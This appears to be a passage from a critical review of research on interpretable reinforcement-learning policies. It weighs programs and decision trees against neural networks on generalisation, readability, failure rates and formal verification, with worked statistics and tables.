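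The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column also shows how many of the networks that had learned the training track finished each unseen track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
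| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The result shows that networks can transfer to these tracks, but not that they can be trained reliably. In training, 13 of 30 runs learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. With the failed runs included, about a third of the networks trained on G-Track-1 finished each unseen track, as did about a quarter of those trained on Aalborg. All four networks that learned Aalborg transferred, but four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 51%, the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval.

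Whether to count failed runs depends on which methods are being compared. NDPS needs a trained network first, and in tests by Verma and colleagues, its programs crashed on the training tracks exactly as often as the DDPG-trained networks. It is therefore reasonable to compare only the successful networks with the successful NDPS programs. PROPEL's programs crashed on their training tracks in only 4% to 16% of runs, so leaving out failures would hide an advantage of that method.

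The experiment also leaves some doubt about the cause. Rajabpour and colleagues took the times for the programs and for the networks trained with the original reward from the 2018 paper, which had three models of each. They did not retrain networks with β = 1 in their own code, so other differences in training could have contributed. Slow driving also doesn't explain everything, because the program was 16 seconds faster per lap than the cautious networks on G-Track-1, yet it finished both unseen tracks while some of the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would stop transferring if they were better optimised for speed. Training programs and networks with both rewards would test this.

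### Karel grids and what the network observes

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a walled grid and picks up or puts down markers. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) introduced LEAPS, a method that searches for programs with loops and conditions. The researchers used LEAPS to find programs for Karel on 8×8 or 12×12 grids, then ran those programs on 100×100 grids.

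A program with a loop can work on a grid of any size. To climb a staircase, Karel can repeat "turn left, move, turn right, move" until it reaches a marker, however many steps there are. On the large grids, LEAPS kept its perfect score on the staircase and maze tasks, while the networks scored at or near zero.

Some of those zeros show a failure to learn the large task, not a failure to transfer. One type of network took the whole grid as input and could not accept a larger one, so the researchers retrained it from scratch on the 100×100 grid. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, received only the same local observations as the programs and was tested for transfer. It solved the small maze but scored 0.04 on the large one.

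Readability alone did not help either. VIPER's decision trees scored 0.69 on the small maze and 0.10 on the large one. The 2021 paper suggests the score fell because the trees could not represent loops and had copied a teacher that transferred poorly.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small ordinary network on the local observations and the robot's last action. Local observations leave out details of the small grid that the network might memorise, and they make general rules such as "follow the right wall" easier to learn. The last action supplies a minimal memory. Without it, the network can receive the same input when the robot is going up the stairs as when it is coming down, even though the two cases need different actions.

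In the table, each pair of numbers gives the average return on the small grid and then on the 100×100 grid.

| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Adding markers to a row | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Collecting markers from four corners | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
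| Collecting markers from every cell | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The small network transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks, in all 30 runs, and outscored the LEAPS programs on two of those four. The consistency across runs makes this much stronger evidence than the racing result.

The comparison does not show which change mattered most. The recurrent network already had the local observations, so those alone were not enough. The new network was simpler, received the last action as an input and was tuned more. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings, whereas the LEAPS scores came from the five runs in the 2021 paper. They chose the settings by training performance, so the large grids were still a fair test of transfer. Further search with LEAPS might also have found better programs.

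The successful network is also barely a black box, because it can receive only about 80 different inputs. Its local view consists of four yes-or-no observations, and there are five possible last actions. Researchers could print its action probabilities for every input. The result therefore shows that a network can generalise when its inputs are simple enough to list, but it provides little evidence about networks that need images or many continuous measurements.

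### Parking and the choice of success measure

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, studied tasks that require repeated manoeuvres. In one, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. Their policy is a state machine, which has a few modes and rules for switching between them. The car drives forward and left until it is close to the car in front, then backwards and right until it is close to the car behind. It repeats this until it can leave, so a tighter space requires more repetitions but no new rules.

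On this task and five others, the state machines did better than networks in the test conditions, though networks also transferred well on two of the six, a pendulum with a different mass and a swimmer with different segment lengths. Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that performed best in training. That run's test score is a fair measure of the chosen policy, but not of how a typical run would perform.

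Rajabpour and colleagues replicated the parking task and counted all the runs, 30 for state machines and 15 for DQN networks. Training spaces were 12 to 13.5 units long, and test spaces were 11 to 12. The researchers tried every policy from 100 starting positions.

| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts in training conditions | 26% | 86% |
| Successful attempts in test conditions | 16% | 18% |
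| Policies that succeeded on all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that succeeded on all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines' success rate fell by 10 percentage points between training and the test, and the networks' fell by 68. As the equation above shows, the 58-point difference between these drops equals the networks' 60-point lead in training minus their 2-point lead in the test. Because the networks still led in the test, the state machines' smaller drop is no reason to prefer the typical state machine in a tight space.

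The more interesting result is that two state machines were perfect and no networks were, because parking requires a policy that never hits another car. But this is weak evidence of a difference between the methods. If networks had the same one-in-fifteen chance of being perfect, 15 runs would produce no perfect network about 36% of the time. At that rate, the best of five state machines would be perfect about 29% of the time, so the original result was either lucky or depended on details that the replication did not reproduce.

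The networks' scores also depended on a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues had to design, because the original task provided only goal and safety conditions. They conclude that parking remains hard for both kinds of policy. Their results support neither the original claim that state machines generalise reliably nor a claim that the two kinds of policy perform equally well.

### A task where programs should win

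Despite their results, Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage. They want benchmarks that require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places to explore. Programs can use a stack or a queue for this, and the same code works for a list of any length.

One test used a maze with corridors two cells wide. Following a wall, which solves the ordinary Karel maze, does not work reliably there, so the agent needs to remember where it has been. Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks on 20×20 mazes, and the networks averaged a return of 0.09 on mazes of that size and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes. A language model guided by FunSearch, a method that evolves programs, wrote a solution after 21 iterations that scored 1.00 on both sizes.

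The program uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. It puts the starting cell in a queue, repeatedly takes out the oldest cell and adds its unvisited neighbours, and stops when it reaches the goal. This finds a shortest path in a maze of any size, so the single program-search run supports the claim that program search can find a program that works on mazes of any size. Comparing that one run with 30 network runs does not establish that the two methods differ in reliability.

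The program and the networks may also have had different inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues describe an agent that senses only the cells around it, but the winning program reads a map of all the walls and the exact position of the goal, and plans the whole route before the robot moves. If the networks had only the local view, the program had a much easier task. A fair test would give the networks the map or make the program discover the walls as it moves. Without such a test, the maze illustrates why programs might generalise better but does not show that they do when both have the same information.

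### When the language model already knows the test

When a language model writes the policy program, a test condition may not be new to the model, because its training data may include the benchmark's documentation, source code and other people's solutions. This is called leakage, and it can make a program appear to generalise when the model has copied part of the answer. Keeping the test maze out of the program search does not prevent this if the maze was in the model's training data.

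PromptPO's language model reproduced the maze layout mentioned earlier from public documentation. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill gave the model no internet access, so it recalled the layout from its training. A program that contains this layout can plan a route without exploring, but a network trained from scratch has to discover the walls.

Their five random grid worlds were a further precaution. Each is a 10×10 board on which the agent loses a point per step and earns 1,000 points for reaching the far corner. Some cells are walls, some make moves fail at random, some can send the agent back to the start, and some end the episode with a 1,000-point penalty. The program receives the board as a grid of numbers representing cell types, but the prompt does not explain what the numbers mean.

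A language model cannot have memorised these boards, but it can still have learned useful algorithms. PromptPO's programs estimated the effects of moves from experience and then planned with methods such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each cell from the values of the cells it leads to. Using such an algorithm is not leakage, because it would also help on a board that nobody had seen. But success on the random boards is then evidence about the general planning methods a language model has learned, as well as about programs as a form of policy.

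For the public tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used a language model to help search the generated programs for copied solutions and privileged information. Such an audit can find a stored maze, but it is less likely to detect that a well-chosen constant in a robot's controller came from the training data. They acknowledge that most of their environments were probably in that data and that the effect is hard to predict.

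Newly generated tasks, suggested earlier as a test for prior knowledge, can also help measure leakage. Researchers would run the program search and train networks on both the public task and new versions of similar difficulty. If the programs beat the networks by 30 points on the public maze but by only 5 on new ones, leakage is a likely reason for the difference. The new versions should stay private until the comparison is finished, because publishing them could put them in the next model's training data.

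## Checking that the tested policy is the one people can read

Qian and colleagues cut their printed decision trees to a depth of three for legibility, which leaves at most eight leaves in each. The returns they report come from the full trees, so the printed trees have no reported score, and anyone who uses a full tree relies on rules missing from the printed version. Scoring the cut trees as well would take only a few more episodes. A parity claim needs a single policy that both earns the return and is simple enough to read. The tested policy can differ from the readable one for several other reasons.

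### What hardening a soft tree discards

Each node in a soft tree sends every state down both branches. The share that goes to one of them is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ))),

where x is the list of observed quantities, β contains a weight for each, φ is a cutoff and α sets how sharply the node switches. Every leaf therefore influences every action, which makes the tree hard to read. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, turn a trained soft tree into an ordinary one as follows:

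1. At each node, keep only the quantity with the largest weight.
2. Divide the cutoff by that weight, so that the node can compare the raw quantity with it.
3. Replace the gradual split with a yes-or-no test.
4. Reduce each leaf to its most probable action.

An example shows how much this can discard. Marton, Grams and colleagues, who developed SYMPOL, print a soft cart-pole tree in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Its first node computes

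−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99.

If the other three quantities are 0, p rises from 0.69 to 0.76 as the pole's angle goes from −0.2 to 0.2 radians. The procedure above keeps only the angle, which has the largest weight, and tests whether it exceeds −0.99/0.94, or −1.05 radians. But an episode ends when the pole leans 0.21 radians, so the angle always passes this test and the policy can never reach the other half of the tree. If the procedure ignored the weights' signs, it would keep the position instead and test whether it is below 0.87.

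Marton and colleagues measured the resulting information loss on five control tasks, with five training runs per method and five test episodes per run. The table shows the trained policy's average return in validation, then the readable policy's average return in the test.

| Task | Soft tree → hardened tree | Network → distilled tree of depth 8 | SYMPOL (no conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 → 128 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 500 |
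| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −89 → −205 | −71 → −75 | −79 → −80 |
| Spacecraft landing | −91 → −221 | 256 → −150 | −9 → −57 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | −4 → −10 | 95 → 96 | 87 → 94 |
| Pendulum | −295 → −1,343 | −169 → −854 | −305 → −323 |

On landing and pendulum, the hardened trees did no better than random play, which scores about −200 and −1,200 respectively. The distilled trees kept about a ninth of the network's lead over random play on landing and a third on pendulum.

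SYMPOL has no conversion step, so something else must have caused its drop from −9 to −57 on the landing task. The researchers used validation reward to choose each method's settings from 60 trials, which could have inflated the −9, and results from five runs can vary a lot by chance. The other columns may include the same effect. Running each policy before and after conversion from the same fresh start states would measure the effect of conversion more cleanly.

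The paper summarises the losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. The average d is 3.1 for hardened trees, 2.5 for distilled trees of depth 8 and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because a gain of 1.04 on mountain car cancels losses of 0.10 to 0.47 on three other tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the order of two losses. On the landing task, distilled trees lost 453 points at depth 5 and 406 at depth 8, but d was 4.8 at depth 5 and 8.2 at depth 8. A parity study should report the loss in points, because its margin is in points.

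A method can have no information loss and still fall far short of parity. In the test, SYMPOL's trees scored −57 on the landing task and the networks scored 241, so the trees improved on random play by about a third as much as the networks did. SYMPOL did much better on cart pole (500 against the networks' 500), acrobot (−80 against −72) and continuous mountain car (94 against 95), with trees that averaged 39, 79 and 23 nodes respectively, counting leaves. These results are promising because the fairly small trees themselves achieved the returns, but five runs are too few to establish parity.

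Marton and colleagues also show what people can learn by reading the trained policy itself. SYMPOL's tree solved a small grid world in which the goal and the lava never move, but its rules only made the agent follow the wall, by keeping an empty space on its left, and avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to find the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The black-box policies did too, but their weights had not revealed the problem beforehand. After retraining on random layouts, SYMPOL produced a tree that solved them.

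### An earlier claim and its user study

Silva and colleagues state in their abstract that their approach "equals or outperforms a neural network on all domains". This is true of their soft trees but not of their hardened trees.

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
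| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The hardened trees did about as well as the network on cart pole and better on wildfire tracking, where two drones try to stay above spreading fires. On the landing task, the hardened tree lost 186 points, and the network itself was weak. The paper calls this tree a threefold improvement on a tree fitted to recorded actions, but that ratio means little because both scores are negative (−88 and −281).

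Their hardened cart-pole tree scored far higher than the score of 128 in the later study. They reported the best of several tree sizes, with at most 32 leaves, while the later study used soft trees of depth 7, which have up to 128 leaves. Larger trees have more nodes to harden, so tree size may explain part of the difference in scores.

Silva and colleagues then asked 15 people to work out what three cart-pole policies would each do in five states. The policies were the hardened tree, a hardened list of rules and a network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic easier. People rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished faster with them. The tree was the same one that scored 499.5, so the evidence on performance and readability concerns the same policy. However, the paper analyses ratings and times but not how often people predicted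 the right action. The study also covers only cart pole, where hardening the tree barely reduced its performance.

### Trees that read the output of a network

A person may be able to follow every test in a tree without knowing what the tests mean. On the two Atari games, the trees by Qian and colleagues receive 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one state of Ms. Pac-Man, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The tree doesn't show how these numbers relate to ghosts, pellets or walls.

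The researchers had a language model turn such paths into plain English. Its explanation for this state was that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs, and that this was a high-certainty scenario because 99.7% of the recorded states in that leaf had the same action. Neither point adds any information about the game. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning and contrast them with the physical inputs in the landing task. The printed tree for that task fires the main engine in a state where the craft is falling and hardly rotating, and a reader can judge whether that is sensible.

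Naming the inputs solves part of the problem. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies policies that choose actions from the answers to yes-or-no questions, called concepts. One concept in Pong might be whether the ball's horizontal velocity is below a certain value. A neural network still answers these questions from the image, but a person can compare its answers with the screen and correct a wrong one, which isn't possible with an unnamed input such as feature 13.

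The algorithm picks a few useful concepts from a long list. The policy can't distinguish states that match on all the chosen concepts, so the algorithm is designed to separate states where the same action would have different values. Let ε be the largest difference in Q for any action between two matching states. The policy's value is then at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² below optimal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 20,000ε, so the bound is of little use for judging a particular policy unless ε is tiny.

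The experiments show that a policy's return can depend heavily on how accurately the network answers the questions. Raman and colleagues scaled returns so that 0 was the lowest and 100 the highest for each task. On cart pole, a policy with three concepts reached 77 when the answers were 95% accurate. At 85% accuracy, no policy exceeded 43, even with more concepts. The network they trained to answer the cart-pole questions was about 85% accurate, mainly because velocities are hard to judge from images. A reader who studied only the rule from concepts to actions would miss the main reason for the low score.

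The rule itself was also a neural network in these experiments, although the paper calls the policies interpretable. This hardly matters on cart pole, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight combinations, and researchers could print the action for each. The Pong policy used 57 concepts, which allow about 10¹⁷ combinations. Many of these can never occur, but a table of the rest would probably still be far too long to read.

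Similarly, if researchers score a tree that reads lists of objects using exact positions, the result supports a claim about the tree alone. If a camera and an object detector will supply the positions in deployment, the researchers should score the tree with the detector's output and publish the detector's error rate.

### What accuracy and trust ratings can show

Qian and colleagues tested readability with 50 participants and one decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. The participants answered four questions by predicting which action the tree would choose in a given state. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts.

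The participants may have read a different tree from the one whose return the paper reports. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12. The example path through the published tree needs features 13, 7 and 11, with cutoffs of about 20 or less, so nobody could follow it with the values in the questions. The values do fit a Ms. Pac-Man tree in an earlier paper by two members of the team, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025). That tree tests exactly features 2, 4 and 12, with cutoffs of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. Qian and Zhao fitted it to 36 states on the boundaries between actions, while the later trees use every state the teacher visited. If the participants read the older tree, their answers are not direct evidence of how well people can read the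 newer one.

Even with the right tree, high accuracy would mean only that people can compare numbers with cutoffs. They could do this just as well if the features were meaningless, because the network had already turned the screen into numbers. All 50 participants also answered the same four questions, so the study's 200 answers cover only four states.

Trust ratings are harder to interpret because people can trust a bad policy. Because the study used only one tree, readers can't tell whether a worse tree would have received lower ratings. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a copy of the tree with two important actions swapped. If both groups reported the same trust, the ratings would not measure whether trust is deserved.

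A better test of readability would have participants find the swapped actions or predict the agent's next action from the game screen. These tasks are closer to what a person checking a policy needs to do. The test should use the full tree that achieved the reported return.

### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

User studies are expensive, so many researchers measure size instead. Kohler and colleagues base their 2025 measures on simulatability, or how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do. They use computing time per action as a stand-in for the effort of working out a single action, and the program's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

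Both measures depend on how the program is written. One policy may use a library that computes a whole network layer in one fast operation, while another runs line by line. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy in plain Python that performs each operation in sequence. The mountain-car policy with three scores, shown near the start, is in this form. Before they did this, policies of the same type had nearly the same measurements regardless of how many parameters they had. Afterwards, the measurements reflected the policies' complexity.

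The two measures can rank a tree and a network in opposite orders. An example is a pair of possible cart-pole policies, a balanced tree with 64 leaves and a network with two hidden layers of four units.

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one action | 6 comparisons | 40 multiplications, plus additions |
| Contents of the whole policy | 63 tests and 64 actions | 50 numbers |

The tree is quicker to follow because each action uses only one path through it, while the network uses all its numbers every time. But the tree takes longer to read in full. Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern in their measurements, where trees did better on time but networks could do better on size when the number of parameters was similar.

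A policy that does well on these measures may still be hard to understand. The small network's 50 numbers take little time to read, but few people could tell from them when the cart will turn left. Calling an input "pole_angle" instead of "s[2]" makes a program clearer but larger in bytes. To support their measures, Kohler and colleagues compared them with earlier user studies rather than testing them on people. The measures agreed with those studies on broad points, such as that trees of different sizes differ in readability.

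The measures also work poorly for programs with loops, because the length of the rewritten version can change with the state. The breadth-first search that solved the wide-corridor maze is short to read but takes many steps to carry out by hand, whereas a large tree is long to read but takes few steps to follow.

### A tree with 1,024 leaves

Most of the near-equal scores that Ringer and Tokic report come from their unpruned trees, which have up to 1,024 leaves. If a tree of that size is balanced, a person can easily trace any single action with ten comparisons. But printing the whole tree, with one line for each test and each leaf, would take 2,047 lines, or about 40 pages.

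Tracing single actions helps after an accident, when people want to know why the policy acted as it did in a particular state. It does not help much with questions about all states, such as whether a lander ever fires a side engine just above the ground. To answer that by hand, a reader would have to check every leaf that applies near the ground. Formal verification software can do this for large trees, but the argument for the policy then depends on the software rather than on people's ability to read the policy.

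On easy tasks, pruning can make a tree small enough to read. Ringer and Tokic cut their cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance, and anyone can read a tree of that size. They measure readability by the number of leaves, but note that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only user studies can show which measures match human understanding.

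### Plotting return against size

The size at which return starts to fall differs between tasks, so a single score and a single size give an incomplete picture. Ringer and Tokic plot return against the number of leaves for every pruned tree, with lines for the teacher and random play. On most tasks, return declines slowly as the trees shrink and then drops sharply. Kohler and colleagues plot return against both of their measures and find that on the landing task, policies can be simplified up to a point without losing return.

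These curves need intervals on both axes if they describe a training method, because each run produces a different tree and size varies as well as return. *ORCAID* (2026), on a method that turns networks with continuous actions into rules, reports size and return at several depths, with intervals based on nine samples, such as a model size of 29 ± 3. Kohler and colleagues also draw intervals on both axes, but each point in their final comparison is a single selected policy. A finished program has a fixed size, so only its return and measured computing time are uncertain.

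To use such a curve for a parity claim, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the sizes to test, the margin and the largest size that counts as readable before seeing any returns. A study in which people look for planted faults could supply the size limit.
2. Produce a policy of each size from every teacher, in its final printed form.
3. Play each policy and its teacher from the same fresh start states, and compute the interval for the difference.
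4. Claim parity with a readable policy only if, at some size within the limit, the whole interval lies above −δ, where δ is the margin. If size varies between runs, its interval must lie within the limit too.

Testing several sizes calls for one of the corrections described earlier, such as testing from the largest size down.

Ringer and Tokic's trees for the continuous-action landing task show that the result can depend on tree size. The table extends the earlier calculation to the pruned trees, again with 100 episodes per policy and a margin of 26 points.

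| Leaves | Difference from teacher | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | −26 | −45 to −7 | Undecided |
| 654 | −43 | −66 to −20 | Undecided |
| 121 | −125 | −153 to −97 | Worse by more than the margin |
| 32 | −56 | −74 to −37 | Worse by more than the margin |
| 29 | −77 | −101 to −53 | Worse by more than the margin |

More episodes might show that the 1,024-leaf tree is within the margin, but few people would read it. With a size limit of 32 leaves, both trees that qualify fail the test. Someone who quoted the largest tree's return but printed the smallest tree would appear to have a readable policy that nearly matches the network, although the table contains no such tree.

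## What a safety argument needs from a parity result

Parity claims often serve as a step in an argument about safety:

1. People or software can check a transparent policy for dangerous behaviour.
2. The transparent policy performs as well as the black box.
3. When mistakes are very costly, nobody should rely on a policy they cannot check if one they can check performs as well.
4. The black box is therefore unjustified in such uses.

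A parity study provides evidence only for step 2, and usually only about mean return. The argument also needs evidence that checking finds real faults and that the transparent policy does not fail more often than the black-box one.

### Rudin's case against an accuracy cost

The best-known defence of this argument is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and suggests a possible rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

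Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm produced a list of three rules that use only age, sex and past offences, and the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But Rudin notes that COMPAS is a black box because its formula is a trade secret, and that it would probably be interpretable if published. The example therefore shows that secrecy and 130 factors brought no gain in accuracy, but it provides little evidence about neural networks.

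In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models. Many different models often reach nearly the best accuracy on a dataset. These models form the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

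Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) objects that some of the most important medical uses of machine learning rely on black boxes to process complex data such as scans. For images, she points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. A person can see which comparisons such a network makes but cannot work out its answer by hand, so it is less transparent than a small decision tree.

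Evidence from other classification tasks is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than trees and rule lists, but only by a limited margin. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), and still described systematic evaluations as scarce.

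In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they concede that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. This matters for parity claims because a decision tree usually has to be small for people to read all of it.

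### From classifiers to control

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both sides can be right. They treat interpretability as a restriction on which classifiers a learning algorithm may choose. A learned classifier's error rate is then the sum of two parts:

error = lowest error possible with the allowed classifiers + extra error from learning on limited data.

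Restricting the choice of models can never lower the error of the best one available, but it can reduce the error added by overfitting. Suppose the best possible network makes errors in 5% of cases and the best small tree in 8%. With little data, overfitting might add 6 percentage points to the network's error and 2 to the tree's, so the tree has the lower total error, 10% against 11%. With more data, overfitting might add only 1 point to the network's error and 0.5 points to the tree's, so the network has the lower total, 6% against 8.5%.

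Simulators can supply almost unlimited experience, so simplicity should help less in simulated control than on a small medical dataset. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues also assumes that the algorithm finds the allowed classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. Reinforcement learning often does not find the best policy of a given form, as in the four-cell grid, where direct training usually failed to find a decision tree with only one question.

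The Rashomon argument carries over better in some respects. Andriushchenko and colleagues found tasks with many optimal policies, some of which can be written as very small trees. Rudin co-wrote a proof that certain mazes always have a shallow optimal tree. But a policy's mistakes can compound, unlike a classifier's, so a simple policy that is nearly always right can still perform badly.

Rudin and colleagues suggest that an accurate simple model for a classification problem is more likely to exist if many kinds of algorithm perform about equally well on it. This practical test is harder to apply to control, because algorithms can perform differently for reasons unrelated to the form of the policy. The landing scores that SLM Lab lists range from 25 to 276, although all of those algorithms train neural networks.

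The same authors see no reason why an interpretable robotic surgeon would be worse than a black-box one, but their evidence comes mainly from image classification. They write that interpretability is generally harder to achieve in reinforcement learning, and that they know of no general interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning that performs well. Their claim is therefore a conjecture for tasks as complex as surgery. Rudin's work is a good reason to try a transparent policy, but it cannot replace a measured comparison on the specific task.

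### Equal returns can hide different failure rates

A lander that earns 200 points for a safe landing every time has the same mean return as one that lands safely 97 times in 100 for 210 points and crashes the other three times for −123. A test of mean return would correctly find parity, but most users would prefer the first lander.

The car-racing results of Verma and colleagues show a similar pattern. The table gives their results for one track, with 25 runs per method.

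| Policy | Median lap time | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 79 s | 6 of 25 |
| Decision tree trained with PROPEL | 78 s | 1 of 25 |
| Program trained with PROPEL | 94 s | 1 of 25 |
| Hand-written controller | 313 s | 0 of 25 |

The tree and the network have almost equal lap times but different crash rates. The difference in crash rates on this track alone could be due to chance, but across all five tracks, 63 of 125 networks crashed, compared with 21 of 125 trees. These figures measure how often training produces a policy that crashes, not how often a trained policy crashes per lap.

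When a policy has not failed in any test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate. If the policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
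| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a tree and a network each complete 100 episodes without failing, the tree's true failure rate could still be nearly 3% while the network's is close to zero. Bounding a policy's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

On cart pole, 30,000 episodes take at most 15 million steps, which is feasible in simulation. If each episode were an hour of operating a real machine, 30,000 episodes would take more than three years. Under certification guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure is conventionally acceptable only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or lower. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

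The rule also assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble the conditions of use, so thirty thousand episodes in calm weather don't bound the failure rate in a storm.

### What verification adds

Testing can only sample a policy's behaviour, but formal verification can prove that a policy has a certain property in every state of a region, including states that no test has visited. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Their network kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test episodes. A 31-node tree distilled from it also played perfectly. They then checked the tree as follows:

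1. They divided the possible states into regions. Within each region the tree takes one action, and a linear formula gives the next state.
2. They wrote the game's movement as logical conditions of the form "if the state is in this region, the next state is given by this formula". They did this for 40 steps, long enough for even the slowest ball to fall to the bottom and return.
3. They added the condition that the ball starts in the upper half, moving down, and never starts moving up again.
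4. They asked Z3, a program that solves such conditions, whether any starting state satisfies all of them. If none does, the tree always returns the ball. The ball then comes back to the upper half and the same reasoning applies again, so the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

Z3 found a starting state from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The researchers found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action and added one test at the top to override it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

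The original network did not lose from that starting state, so distillation had introduced a fault that the equal scores did not reveal. The network may have had other faults, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing. This is good evidence for step 1 of the safety argument, because software found a fault that testing had missed and people could then repair it.

### The property and the model must be right

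A proof covers only the property that the researchers wrote down. Bastani and colleagues also trained a cart-pole tree, and both the tree and its teacher earned the maximum return of 200. A stable policy would make the cart and pole settle into the goal position, but neither policy was stable. The reward only required the pole not to fall.

They obtained a stable tree by using a different teacher, a controller designed with a model of the system. They proved that the tree is stable from any state in which all four quantities are within 0.03 of the goal. Episodes start with each quantity within 0.05 of the goal, so those states make up only about 13% (0.6⁴) of the possible starting states, although the full region they verified may be larger.

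Verma and colleagues proved that if the last six readings of engine speed differ by less than 0.003 in total, one of their racing programs changes its acceleration command by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. The proof of this smoothness property took 0.49 seconds. It does not show whether the car stays on the track, because that would require a model of the car and the track.

A proof about a policy's consequences also depends on the model of its environment. The Pong proof assumes perfect bounces, no friction and a minimum vertical speed. For another cart-pole tree, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and under a linear approximation of the physics.

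"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so it checked only robustness for that game, meaning how far the inputs can change before the policy picks a different action. The check took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and was unfinished after an hour on a fifth. But robustness does not imply good play, since a policy that always takes the same action is perfectly robust.

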